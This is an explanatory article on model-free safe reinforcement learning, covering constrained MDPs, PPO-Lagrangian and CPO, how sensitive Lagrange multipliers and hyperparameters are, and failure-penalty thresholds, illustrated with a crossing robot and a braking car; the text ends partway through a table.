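# Safe reinforcement learning without a system model: what it gains and how far it depends on hand-tuned settings

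## What are safe reinforcement learning and model-free control?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns a control rule by trial and error. The program tries actions, receives a numerical score after each one, and adjusts the rule to raise later scores. Safe reinforcement learning adds the requirement that the controlled system, such as a drone, a robot arm or a power grid, stay out of certain situations while it does its job. Many of the methods are model-free, meaning that the program is neither given a description of how the system responds to commands nor builds one.

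The cart-pole, a standard classroom problem, illustrates the basic terms. A cart runs along a short track with a pole hinged on top, and the task is to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart left or right. The *state* is everything that matters about the system at one moment, which here is the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The *action* is the push. The *policy*, which control engineers call the controller, is the rule that maps a state to an action. In current work it is usually a neural network. The *dynamics* are the way the state changes in response to an action, and they depend on physical properties such as the cart's mass and the pole's length.

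After each step the program receives a *reward*, a number that the designer has defined to be high when, for instance, the pole is near vertical. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, which is one run from start to finish. Designers normally discount future rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t, where the *discount factor* γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one.

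### The constrained problem

Safety enters through a second signal, the *cost*. The designer might charge a cost of 1 for every step the cart spends beyond a mark near the end of the track, and 0 otherwise. The usual formal problem is then the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, write in essentially this form:

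$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

Here π is the policy, s and a are the state and action at step t, r is the reward, c is the cost and d is the cost limit. E is the expected value, the average over all the episodes the policy could produce, given randomness in the starting state, the system and the policy. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost is at most d. A problem with several kinds of violation has a separate cost and limit for each.

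If the discount factor applies to the cost as well as the reward, as it does above, a violation 300 steps into an episode counts for about 5 per cent of one at the start (again with γ = 0.99). Some formulations leave the cost undiscounted for a finite episode, so the same d can correspond to quite different amounts of actual violation.

### Three meanings of "safe"

Keeping expected cost below a limit is the weakest meaning of "safe" in common use. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) sorts safety requirements into three levels. At the lowest, the designer only encourages safe behaviour, by penalising violations or bounding their expected total. The middle level requires a constraint to hold with at least a chosen probability, and the highest requires it to hold at every step. The CMDP belongs to the lowest level. Kushwaha and Biron likewise call its constraint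 weaker than a hard constraint at every step, and different in kind from a constraint on probability.

Two policies can have the same expected cost but very different probabilities of a safety violation. Suppose each step outside the safe region has a cost of 1, with no discounting, and the limit on expected cost is 5. One policy spends five steps outside in every episode. Another stays inside in 99 episodes out of 100 and spends 500 steps outside in the remaining one. Both have an expected cost of exactly 5 and satisfy the CMDP's constraint, yet the probability of a violation in an episode is 100 per cent for the first and 1 per cent for the second. An engineer's choice between them would depend on whether a violation means a scuffed bumper or a broken robot, and the expected cost reflects that difference only if the designer has built it into the cost signal.

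*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) works through an even smaller case. Going left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and going right stops both. With a limit of 5 on expected damage, the optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time. Its damage averages 5, but these odds imply that one episode in six has no damage and more than one in eight has over ten units. If the limit must hold in every episode, the optimal policy goes left exactly five times and then right. The expected return is the same, so the looser constraint only adds variance here. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists this stricter requirement, total cost within the limit with probability 1, as a separate problem. The requirement still permits violations as long as their total stays within the limit.

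Probability constraints also differ in the period they cover. Brunke and colleagues state theirs for each time step, whereas *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) requires the system to remain in the safe set for the whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ. If a system is safe with probability 0.999 at each step and the steps are independent, it has only about a 37 per cent chance of staying safe for 1,000 steps.

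Mestres and colleagues point out that a suitable cost signal can make the expected-cost limit imply the probability limit, although the two are not equivalent. With an undiscounted cost of 1 per violating step, the chance of at least one violation can never exceed the expected number of violations, so d = 0.01 keeps that chance at or below 1 per cent. But the same limit also rules out the policy described above that fails in only one episode out of 100, because its expected cost is 5. *Towards Safe Continuing Task Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Chamon and Paternain, 2021) makes a similar conversion for discounted sums. The threshold depends on the required probability, the discount factor and how long safety has to hold, and the conversion assumes that a sufficiently safe policy exists.

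### Safe afterwards, or safe throughout

All of these definitions apply to a given policy. Training produces a long series of policies, most of them worse than the final one, and the program has to run them to learn anything. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore separate learning a safe policy from learning it safely. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formalizes learning safely within the CMDP by requiring every policy the program chooses to run, not just the final one, to have an expected cost of at most d. The cost of a particular run may still exceed d. Experimenters also can't observe an expected cost directly, so they estimate it by averaging a finite number of runs.

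Ordinary RL guarantees neither kind of safety, and most safe RL methods focus mainly on making the finished policy safe. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) reports that methods based on penalties or expected costs can be unsafe during training, especially at the start, and usually settle on a safer policy without any formal guarantee. How much this matters depends on where the training takes place, since crashing a drone ten thousand times in simulation costs only electricity.

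Some theoretical work aims to close this gap without a system model. Mestres and colleagues prove that if the first policy is safe, their algorithm will, with high probability, keep the constraint violation within a margin throughout training. The margin shrinks as the number of trial runs per update grows, but part of it remains if the estimates are biased, as they are in popular algorithms. They also trained policies for a humanoid robot and a small drone this way, but they acknowledge that their practical implementation does not meet all the assumptions of the proof, so the guarantee does not yet cover those policies.

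### System models, parameters and hyperparameters

A *system model* is an explicit description of the dynamics that can predict the next state. Brunke and colleagues write it as

$$x_{k+1} = f_k(x_k, u_k, w_k)$$

where x is the state, u the action (control engineers say "input") and w random disturbance. For the cart-pole, Newton's laws supply the function f, apart from a few constants. Those constants are *model parameters*: masses, lengths, friction coefficients. They belong to the physical system and have true values, at least approximately, so an engineer can weigh the cart or look up the motor's data sheet. Where direct measurement is awkward, as when a robot picks up a parcel of unknown mass, recorded data can take its place. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a tutorial on combining machine learning with control theory, give the simplest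 version. For a system whose next state is a linear function of the present state and action, least-squares regression picks the coefficients that best reproduce the recorded next states, and it does so in closed form, with no search.

A *hyperparameter*, or setting, is another sort of number. The designer fixes it before training and the policy's own updates never change it. One example is the step size α in the basic update rule of many RL methods,

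$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \alpha\,\widehat{\nabla J}(\theta_k)$$

in which θ stands for the weights of the policy network, J for the quantity to minimise (the negative of the expected return) and the last term for an estimate, from sampled experience, of the direction in which J rises. If α is too small, learning crawls; if it is too large, learning becomes erratic. No scale or sensor will read off the right value, because α is a property of the training procedure and not of the cart. People find such numbers by training with several candidates and comparing the results. The appendix of *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (2024) gives a glimpse of the practice: for one setting, β, it lists 0.3, 1, 3 and 10, values spread over more than a factor of thirty.

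If the cart gets a heavier load, an engineer with a model changes the mass in one equation. A model-free method has no mass value to change, so the engineer usually has to train again to find out whether the old settings still work.

### Three tools that use a model

Control theory has its own means of enforcing constraints, and three of them come up repeatedly in work on safe RL.

*Model predictive control* (MPC) uses a system model to plan a short sequence of actions that respects the constraints, applies only the first action, then measures the new state and plans again. The model's accuracy limits how good the plan can be, and the computer has to finish planning before the next action is due.

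The other two address the problem that a system can obey its limits now and still break them a moment later. A cart moving at full speed toward the nearby end of its track has not yet violated a limit, but it is about to. A *control barrier function* (CBF) is a function of the state that is positive inside a safe set and zero on its edge. It comes with a condition on the action that keeps a system that starts inside the set from leaving it. In a common form, the condition is that the function may shrink by at most a fixed fraction per step. Checking the condition requires predicting the next state, which is what the model is used for.

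A *safety filter* checks each action the policy proposes before it reaches the system. It passes safe actions through unchanged and replaces any other with the nearest action that keeps the system safe. To decide whether an action is safe, the filter may use a CBF or check that a backup plan exists that leads to a state known to be harmless.

### What engineers give up, and why they accept it

Schoellig and colleagues compare families of learning-based control methods by the prior knowledge they need and the guarantees available for the closed loop, meaning the controller and system running together. The table below abridges their comparison. A Gaussian process (second row) is a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction, and Bayesian optimisation (third row) is a search method that needs few trials.

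| Method family | Prior knowledge | Data | Closed-loop guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression for the dynamics | Linear structure, or a chosen set of basis functions | Recorded states and actions | Robust stability; constraint satisfaction, robust or probabilistic |
| Gaussian process for the dynamics | Prior mean, covariance kernel, noise model | Recorded states and actions | Probabilistic constraint satisfaction; stability and worst-case safety from confidence regions |
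| Bayesian optimisation of a controller | Structure of the controller | A few trials on the hardware | Those of the chosen controller |
| Model-based RL | As for model-free RL, with optional structure in the model | Typically fewer samples than model-free RL | Safety through added certificates or filters, or CMDP constraints |
| Model-free RL | Reward, states and actions; "no knowledge of the dynamics" | Very many interactions | "None intrinsic" |

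The guarantees in the upper rows hold only under their assumptions, and the tutorial includes an example in which a wrongly chosen kernel or basis yields biased and overconfident predictions. Still, an engineer can state and check those assumptions. The methods in the last row offer nothing comparable. The word "intrinsic" allows for an external safety filter, but adding one generally requires a model. Krasowski and colleagues state that a hard guarantee, the strictest level of safety, requires a model whose predictions cover everything safety-relevant that the real system might do, and that provably safe methods do not apply where no such model exists. They see the absence of an explicit model as the main advantage of the softer methods, and recommend these for settings where an unsafe action does no major damage.

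Contact is a large part of the reason for using model-free RL on machines that can break. When a foot strikes the ground or a gripper closes on a cup, the forces change abruptly, and a planner must also decide which contacts to make and when. According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), solving these planning problems repeatedly within a tight control cycle remains challenging, and an optimiser may favour actions that exploit an error in the model. Deep RL, which uses neural networks, does much of the computation during training, leaving only one pass through a network at run time. *RL-Augmented MPC for Non-Gaited Legged and Hybrid Locomotion* (2026) adds that policies trained this way handle contact implicitly and make it simpler to use cameras and other sensors, which typically need their own carefully engineered processing chain in traditional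 designs.

Another reason is high dimensionality. One classical way to find the largest safe set computes a value for every point on a grid over the state space, and Schoellig and colleagues note that the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 100 grid points per variable, a cart-pole with four state variables needs 10^8 points, while a rigid drone with twelve needs 10^24. Other systems have no adequate model because their physics is too complicated or not yet understood. The tutorial's examples of what RL can do on demanding machines are autonomous drone racing and four-legged locomotion.

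The phrase "no knowledge of the dynamics" describes the learning algorithm, but the project around it may still rely on such knowledge. In robotics, the common approach is to train a policy in a simulator and then transfer it to the hardware, and a simulator is a system model that somebody had to write.

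## How does a policy learn a constraint without a model?

A model-free program learns only from records of the states that occurred, the actions the policy took, and the rewards and costs that followed. An example, which later sections also use, shows what it can learn from these records. A robot must cross a floor at one of two speeds. Crossing fast earns a reward of 1, whether or not the robot falls, and it falls with probability 0.1. Crossing slowly earns 0.4, and the robot never falls. A fall has a cost of 1, and the limit on expected cost is 0.05, or one fall in 20 crossings.

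The designer chose the rewards, the cost and the limit, but the 0.1 depends on the friction of the floor, the robot's weight and the strength of its motors. Anyone who knows the 0.1 can calculate that the best policy is to cross fast half the time, which gives an expected cost of exactly 0.05 and an expected return of 0.7. The program has to find that policy without knowing the 0.1.

### Where the dynamics drop out

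The methods in this section all use the *policy gradient*, the direction in which to change the policy network's weights θ so that the expected return J(θ) rises fastest. (J now stands for the return itself, so training climbs it.) Call the full record of an episode a trajectory, τ. Its probability is a product of three kinds of factor:

$$p_\theta(\tau) = \rho_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

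Here ρ₀ is the probability of the starting state, π_θ the probability that the policy picks the action, and P the probability of the next state, which is to say the dynamics. The expected return is the sum of p_θ(τ)R(τ) over all possible trajectories, where R(τ) is the return of one of them. Nobody can carry out that sum, but the identity ∇p = p ∇log p turns its gradient into an average, and a program can estimate an average by sampling:

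$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\theta}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)\big]$$

The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$\log p_\theta(\tau) = \log\rho_0(s_0) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Big(\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t) + \log P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

The gradient acts on each term separately. The terms with ρ₀ and P have a gradient of zero, because neither contains θ, and only the policy's terms are left. Changing the network's weights changes how often the robot goes fast, but it doesn't change how slippery the floor is. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) marks the same two terms as zero and credits the resulting estimator to Ronald Williams's work of 1992:

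$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\theta}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

The program can compute everything inside the brackets, because it can differentiate log π through the network and has recorded the return R(τ). Replacing R(τ) with the total cost C(τ) gives the gradient of the expected cost. The dynamics don't appear in the formula, but they still affect the result by determining which trajectories are sampled.

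*PIPPS* (2019) contrasts this approach with one that uses a model. A program that knows or has estimated the dynamics can predict a trajectory and differentiate it step by step with the chain rule, which shows how a slightly harder push would change every later state. Without a model, the program learns only that a certain sequence of pushes produced a certain total.

### The price in samples and in falls

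Suppose the crossing robot picks fast and slow with equal probability, and a single weight θ controls the choice through a logistic curve. The true gradient of the expected cost is then 0.025. In the sampled estimate, a crossing with a fall contributes 0.5 and any other crossing contributes 0. One crossing in 20 has a fall, so the estimate averages 0.025 over many crossings. But a batch of 20 crossings has a 36 per cent chance of containing no falls. The estimated gradient is then zero, and speed appears to have no effect on safety.

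The robot needs about 1,900 crossings to bring the standard error down to a tenth of the true value, and about 95 of them end in a fall. If a fast crossing led to a fall only once in 1,000 attempts, the same relative accuracy would take about 200,000 crossings and still about 100 falls. So with this plain estimator, a rarer failure takes many more crossings to estimate, but the number of falls stays about the same.

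The program must also average over trajectories from the current policy, so it collects a new batch after every round of updates. The experiments behind *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for the SafePO library of safe RL algorithms, use 10 million steps per training run, or 100 million for a four-legged robot called Doggo. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) used 35 million steps per run. A physical robot making 50 decisions a second would have to move nonstop for eight days to complete 35 million steps. In simulation, a run of that length took about 23 hours on a single processor core, and the study needed 2,480 runs.

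Until the first fall, every recorded cost is zero, so nothing in the data discourages fast crossings, while the rewards already favour them. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) described the goal for real-world learning as something like a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them. The policy gradient alone can't do this. A network may generalise from one fall to similar states, so it needs fewer falls, but it still needs at least one. Assigning a cost to warning signs, such as leaning too far, also helps, but choosing the angle limit requires some knowledge of the dynamics, namely when the robot can no longer catch itself.

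### One iteration of PPO-Lagrangian

In 2019 Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combined proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, with a classical way of handling constraints. The result, PPO-Lagrangian, replaces the constrained problem with a single objective:

$$L(\theta) = J_R(\theta) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\theta) - d\big)$$

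J_R is the expected return, J_C the expected cost and d the cost limit. The *Lagrange multiplier* λ is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of cost. The usual version adjusts λ during training, but the rest of the procedure is easier to follow with λ fixed. When λ is fixed, the term λd is constant, so it vanishes from the gradient and the cost limit has no influence on training. The finished policy's cost may end up above or below the limit, and the only way to find out which is to measure it.

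At the start of each iteration, the program runs the current policy, typically for 20,000 steps, and stores each state, action, reward and cost, along with the probability the policy assigned to the action.

It then fits two *critics*. A critic is a network that predicts, from the state, the discounted total still to come, and the program trains one on rewards and the other on costs. The critics provide the *advantage* of each action, which is how much better or worse things went than the critic predicted. Over a single step, the surprise in the reward is

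$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where V is the reward critic, and the cost version has the same form. Subtracting a prediction that does not depend on the action leaves the average gradient unchanged but makes the estimate less noisy. The standard estimator then adds up the surprises of later steps, multiplying the weight by γκ for each step of delay. (Papers usually write λ for κ as well, although it has nothing to do with the multiplier.) With the common values γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.95, a surprise 50 steps after an action has a weight of about 5 per cent. If the robot stumbles and takes 50 steps to fall, the fall hardly counts against the stumble until the cost critic has learned to predict falls from the states in between.

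The cost critic can predict that falls are likely from a given state under the current policy. It is not a system model, because it can't predict the next state or what would happen under a different policy.

Next, the program merges the two advantages into one number per action. In the SafePO code this is

$$A = \frac{A_r - \lambda A_c}{1+\lambda}$$

For the robot that picks both speeds equally often, going fast has a reward advantage of 0.3 (a reward of 1 against an average of 0.7) and, on average, a cost advantage of 0.05 (a fall probability of 0.1 against an average of 0.05). With λ = 2, the combined advantage is about +0.07, so the update makes fast crossings more frequent, whereas with λ = 10 it is about −0.02 and the update makes them less frequent. Dividing by 1 + λ keeps a large multiplier from inflating the update and doesn't change the sign of the combined advantage.

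The last step changes the policy. A single small gradient step would waste most of the information in 20,000 samples, but Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, warned that repeated steps on the same data often change the policy destructively. Their remedy was to limit the incentive to move away from the old policy. Let ρ_t be the probability of the recorded action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. PPO maximises the average of

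$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

where "clip" cuts ρ_t off at the two bounds. With ε = 0.2, an action with a positive advantage earns nothing further once its probability is 20 per cent above the old value. An action with a negative advantage earns nothing further once its probability is 20 per cent below. The program makes several passes over the data, throws them away and starts the next iteration. At 20,000 steps each, SafePO's 10 million steps amount to 500 iterations.

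Schulman and colleagues chose the clipping value of 0.2 after testing three values on seven simulated robot tasks, none of which had a safety constraint. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, compared with 0.76 at 0.1, 0.70 at 0.3 and −0.39 without clipping. The 0.2 setting has since become the default in safe RL too.

### Putting the constraint into each step

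Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) does not need a fixed price for cost. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, instead wrote the cost limit into every update. At each iteration the program looks for a change Δθ in the network's weights that solves

$$\max_{\Delta\theta}\; g^\top\Delta\theta \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_k) - d + b^\top\Delta\theta \le 0, \qquad \tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^\top H\,\Delta\theta \le \delta$$

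The vectors g and b are the gradients of expected return and expected cost at the current policy π_k. CPO estimates both from sampled episodes, so it is as model-free as PPO-Lagrangian. The first constraint requires that a linear prediction of the next policy's cost not exceed d. The second keeps the step inside a *trust region*, where that prediction should be reasonably accurate. It bounds the KL divergence, which measures how much the new action probabilities differ from the old ones, and H describes how this divergence grows with the size of the step.

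At every update, CPO gets a new multiplier for the cost constraint from solving the problem. With one constraint, an exact formula gives the multiplier. Because the straight-line prediction is only approximate, CPO then checks the proposed step against the sampled data and shortens it until the estimated cost is acceptable. If no step within the trust region would satisfy the constraint, CPO takes a step to lower the cost without considering the reward.

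Achiam and colleagues also proved a bound on how far an exact solution of the trust-region problem, before the straight-line approximation, can overshoot the limit:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here ε_C is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy's actions have in any state. With the common settings δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the permitted overshoot is about 1,400 times ε_C. If the cost is at most 1 per step, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the bound is informative only when ε_C is below roughly 0.07. A single state in which the new policy's actions raise the expected future cost by 0.1 is enough to make the bound uninformative. According to the paper, an update with a strict guarantee would take steps too small to be practical. Its experiments mostly relied on an extra safety margin, in which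 the program learned to predict the probability of entering an unsafe state within a fixed time and added that probability to the cost.

The evidence on how well CPO works is mixed. In the original experiments, with simulated robots running in circles or collecting objects, it held the cost close to the limit, while a method with a gradually updated multiplier often overshot or overcorrected. Ray and colleagues got a different result on 18 navigation tasks whose layout changed in every episode. They scaled the results so that ordinary PPO, which ignores safety, had a return of 1 and an excess cost of 1. On that scale, CPO had a return of 0.78 but an excess cost of 0.59. PPO-Lagrangian, with an updated multiplier, cut the excess cost to 0.03, but its return was only 0.24. These figures average three runs per task. CPO's straight-line approximation may work less well on more varied tasks, though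 the comparison does not isolate the cause. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a successor benchmark, reports that the cost oscillates around the limit under both methods, more noticeably under PPO-Lagrangian.

CPO is also harder to program. The designer doesn't have to choose a multiplier or a step size for the policy, but does have to set the size of the trust region, δ (0.01 in *Safety-Gymnasium*), the number of iterations of an approximate equation solver (15), and how many times the program may shorten a step.

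### An inventory of the settings

The table lists the main numbers PPO-Lagrangian needs, in the order an iteration uses them. The SafePO column combines the library's documentation with the fuller list that *Safety-Gymnasium* published for the same algorithms. Both columns include the learning rate for λ, which a fixed multiplier would not need.

| Stage | Setting | SafePO | Spoor and colleagues |
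|---|---|---|---|
| Collect | Steps per iteration | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Collect | Steps per run | 10 million (Doggo: 100 million) | 35 million |
| Critics | Discount factor γ | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Critics | Advantage coefficient κ, reward and cost | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Critics | Learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| Combine | Initial λ | 0.001 | 1.0 |
| Combine | Learning rate for λ | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| Combine | Cost limit d | 25 | 10 and 25 (navigation); 25 and 400 (speed limits) |
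| Update | Clipping range ε | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Update | Policy learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| Update | Passes over the data | 40 | 20 |
| Update | Samples per gradient step | 64 | 1,024 |
| Update | Target KL divergence | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Network | Units per hidden layer | 64 (Ant and Doggo: 256) | 512 |

Many of the rows agree, but some differ widely. From the same 20,000 samples, SafePO's settings allow about 12,500 gradient steps and those of Spoor and colleagues about 400, unless a check on the KL divergence ends the passes early. Their starting values of λ differ by a factor of 1,000. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts even higher, at 10, and *RECREG* (2026) lists 10 and 100. Differences in tasks and cost scales account for some of this variation, but a newcomer looking for the usual starting value will find a range from 0.001 to 100.

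One way to sort these numbers is to ask which ones an ideal optimiser, which always finds the best policy, would still need. It would need the reward function, the cost function and the cost limit, because these define the task. A warehouse manager can say how many falls per thousand crossings are tolerable without knowing anything about neural networks, and an engineer who uses MPC needs that number too. The ideal optimiser would not need a clipping range, a learning rate or a batch size. These only affect how the algorithm searches for a policy, and nobody outside the project has a reason to prefer one value to another. The multiplier belongs in this second group, since the task and the dynamics together already determine what it should be.

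The discount factor for costs is harder to classify, because it is part of the constraint. *RECREG* tries 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. A violation 50 steps ahead has a weight of 0.5 per cent at 0.9 and 61 per cent at 0.99. But Ray and colleagues judge the finished policy by its undiscounted cost per episode, and by that measure the discount factor is one more number that steers training.

People often choose the task's numbers by convention too. Ray and colleagues themselves call the cost limit "a human-selected hyperparameter", and Spoor and colleagues observe that experimenters often set it to an arbitrary value without considering how restrictive it is for the task. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) changed the limit to 0 for PPO-Lagrangian and CPO but kept the other defaults from OpenAI's Safety Gym benchmark. It describes those defaults as "hand-tuned",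 and they were originally used with a different constraint.

Some seemingly routine choices also affect the multiplier. SafePO found that rescaling observations to a standard range consistently helped, but rescaling rewards did not always. Halving every reward halves the λ that gives the same balance between reward and cost, so a multiplier copied from another project is of little use without that project's reward scale.

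### Why the right weight depends on the floor

For the crossing robot, a fast crossing is worth 1 − 0.1λ on average and a slow one is worth 0.4, so the two are equal at λ = 6. Below 6, the best policy always goes fast and falls twice as often as the limit allows. Above 6, it always goes slowly, which is safe but earns 0.4 when 0.7 was possible. At exactly 6, every mixture of the two speeds scores the same, so even with the right λ, maximizing the score may not produce the half-and-half policy that solves the constrained problem.

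Now suppose that someone lays a rubber mat and the fall probability drops to 0.05. The rewards, the cost of a fall and the limit stay the same, but the tie moves to λ = 12. In general, the tie is at λ = 0.6/p, where p is the probability that a fast crossing ends in a fall. The designer chose the 0.6, but p depends on the dynamics. The derivation of the policy gradient removed the dynamics from the formula, yet they still affect the value of λ that the designer is supposed to set by hand.

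With a fixed weight, making the floor safer can cause the policy to violate its constraint. On a floor where p = 0.2, a weight of 4 is enough to make the robot go slowly. If the floor improves to p = 0.1, the same weight makes going fast the better choice, and the robot falls in one crossing out of ten, which is twice the limit.

An engineer who knew p could calculate the weight in advance. Without p, the engineer can only test a weight by training with it and counting the falls. More generally, Ray and colleagues write that there is "no invertible map" from a safety specification to the correct trade-off that a designer could check before training. When Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot, a fixed weight of 1 led to massive constraint costs, and a weight of 5 produced a policy that never learned to earn any reward.

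The data can supply part of the missing fact. Spoor and colleagues rescale the cost gradient at each update to the length of the reward gradient, so that λ = 1 always gives the two equal influence. For the crossing robot, this would put the tie at λ = 1 on any floor, because the ratio of the two lengths is 0.6/p, estimated from recorded falls. This holds exactly only because a single weight controls the robot's choice and the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. In a network with thousands of weights, the gradients usually don't, and λ = 1 is then only a starting point. Because of the rescaling, a λ from their paper is also not comparable with one from the SafePO code, even though both use the same symbol and name.

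## How large must a failure penalty be?

For the crossing robot, no fixed weight on falls could reliably produce the half-and-half policy that was best under a limit of one fall in 20 crossings. If the limit is zero, the best policy is to cross slowly every time, and any weight above 6 produces it. So if the aim is never to fail, the designer only has to set the weight above a threshold rather than at one exact value.

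A *failure penalty* is a fixed amount p that the program subtracts from the reward when the system fails. It appeals to engineers largely because it works with any ordinary RL algorithm and needs no cost critic or multiplier. But the value that p must exceed depends on what the system can still do shortly before it fails.

### States that are already lost

A car travelling at 20 metres per second, with brakes that can slow it by 8 metres per second every second, needs 25 metres to stop. If a pedestrian is standing 15 metres ahead, the car hasn't hit them yet, but it will. Braking hard only delays the collision from 0.75 seconds to about 0.92. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) uses a similar car to illustrate *irrecoverable* states, which are not failures themselves but from which every sequence of actions leads to one.

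The *viability kernel* is the set of states from which some controller can avoid failure forever. At 20 metres per second, the car is inside the kernel when it is more than 25 metres from the pedestrian. Every state outside the kernel is either a failure or irrecoverable.

A designer can define failure, such as the car touching a person, without knowing anything about the dynamics, but the edge of the kernel depends on the brakes, the tyres and the road. On ice, where the same car might slow by only 2 metres per second every second, it needs 100 metres to stop. A car 60 metres from a person can therefore stop in time on dry asphalt but not on ice. A model-free program gets no signal when the car crosses this edge, because the penalty arrives only with the collision.

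### The threshold theorem

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, compared two problems. In the constrained problem, the goal is to find the controller with the highest return among those that never fail when they start inside the viability kernel. In the penalised problem, every controller is allowed, and the goal is to maximise

$$G(x,u) - p\,\gamma^{\,t_f}$$

where G is the discounted return of controller u from state x, and t_f is the number of steps until it fails. The second term is zero if it never fails.

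They proved that there is a finite threshold p\* such that, for every penalty p above it, every optimal controller of the penalised problem is safe and also optimal for the constrained problem. The proof assumes deterministic dynamics, bounded rewards and a maximum time to failure, T_f, within which every irrecoverable state leads to failure whatever the controller does.

A controller that stays inside the kernel never incurs the penalty, so its score doesn't depend on p. If it leaves, it incurs the penalty within T_f steps and can collect only a limited amount of reward before then, so raising p lowers its score. Once p is large enough, every irrecoverable state has a lower value than any state inside the kernel. The size of the penalty also doesn't affect which safe controller is best, because none of them ever incurs it. In theory, then, a penalty far above p\* does not make the controller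 any more cautious.

For discrete time steps, the paper gives a value of p\* that is always sufficient:

$$p^\star = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T_f}}\left[R_U\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T_f+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{R_{\text{leave}}-R_{\text{stay}}}{\gamma} - V_{\min}\right]$$

R_U is the highest reward per step in an irrecoverable state, so the first term is the most reward a system in such a state can collect before it fails. The second term compares the highest reward for a step that does not keep the system in the kernel with the lowest reward for a step that does. V_min is the lowest value of any state inside the kernel. Dividing by γ^{T_f} offsets the discounting of a penalty that arrives T_f steps late.

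Massiani and colleagues also calculated the exact threshold in one case. A robot drives on a shelf and can fall off one end. It receives a reward of −1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end, which takes up to 5 units, and +1 per unit of time while it is falling, so the reward deliberately favors falling. Time is continuous, and a reward at time t has weight e^{−t/τ}, so a larger τ makes the controller more far-sighted. With τ = 1, the penalty for hitting the ground must exceed 4.4 if the fall lasts 1 unit of time, 39 if it lasts 3 and 295 if it lasts 5.

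The effect of τ is less regular. For a fall of 1 unit, the threshold drops from 59 at τ = 0.2 to 4.4 at τ = 1, then rises to 5.4 at τ = 10. When τ is small, the controller gives little weight to a future crash, so the penalty must be very large. Raising τ gives the crash more weight, but also gives more weight to the long, unrewarding drive to safety.

One practical lesson from the paper is to penalise the earliest sign of an inevitable failure. If the robot is penalised as it goes over the edge of a shelf, and the episode ends there, a penalty of 1 is enough however long the fall would have lasted. But the designer has to know which states are irrecoverable, and that is easier to judge when a robot goes over an edge than when it has started to lean.

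### The bound in numbers

Thomas and colleagues derived a simpler bound. In their version, the system stays in the failed state permanently and receives a penalty of C at every step, which is equivalent to a single penalty of C/(1 − γ) at the moment of failure. All rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and H\* is the maximum number of steps before an unsafe action ends in failure.

At best, an unsafe action earns r_max for H\* steps and −C from then on. At worst, a safe action earns r_min forever. Multiplying both discounted totals by 1 − γ shows that the safe action always scores higher if

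$$r_{\min} > (1-\gamma^{H^*})\,r_{\max} - \gamma^{H^*}\,C
\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad
C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}$$

The table applies this bound to rewards between 0 and 1.

| H\* (steps) | C must exceed, γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 | 0.11 | 0.010 |
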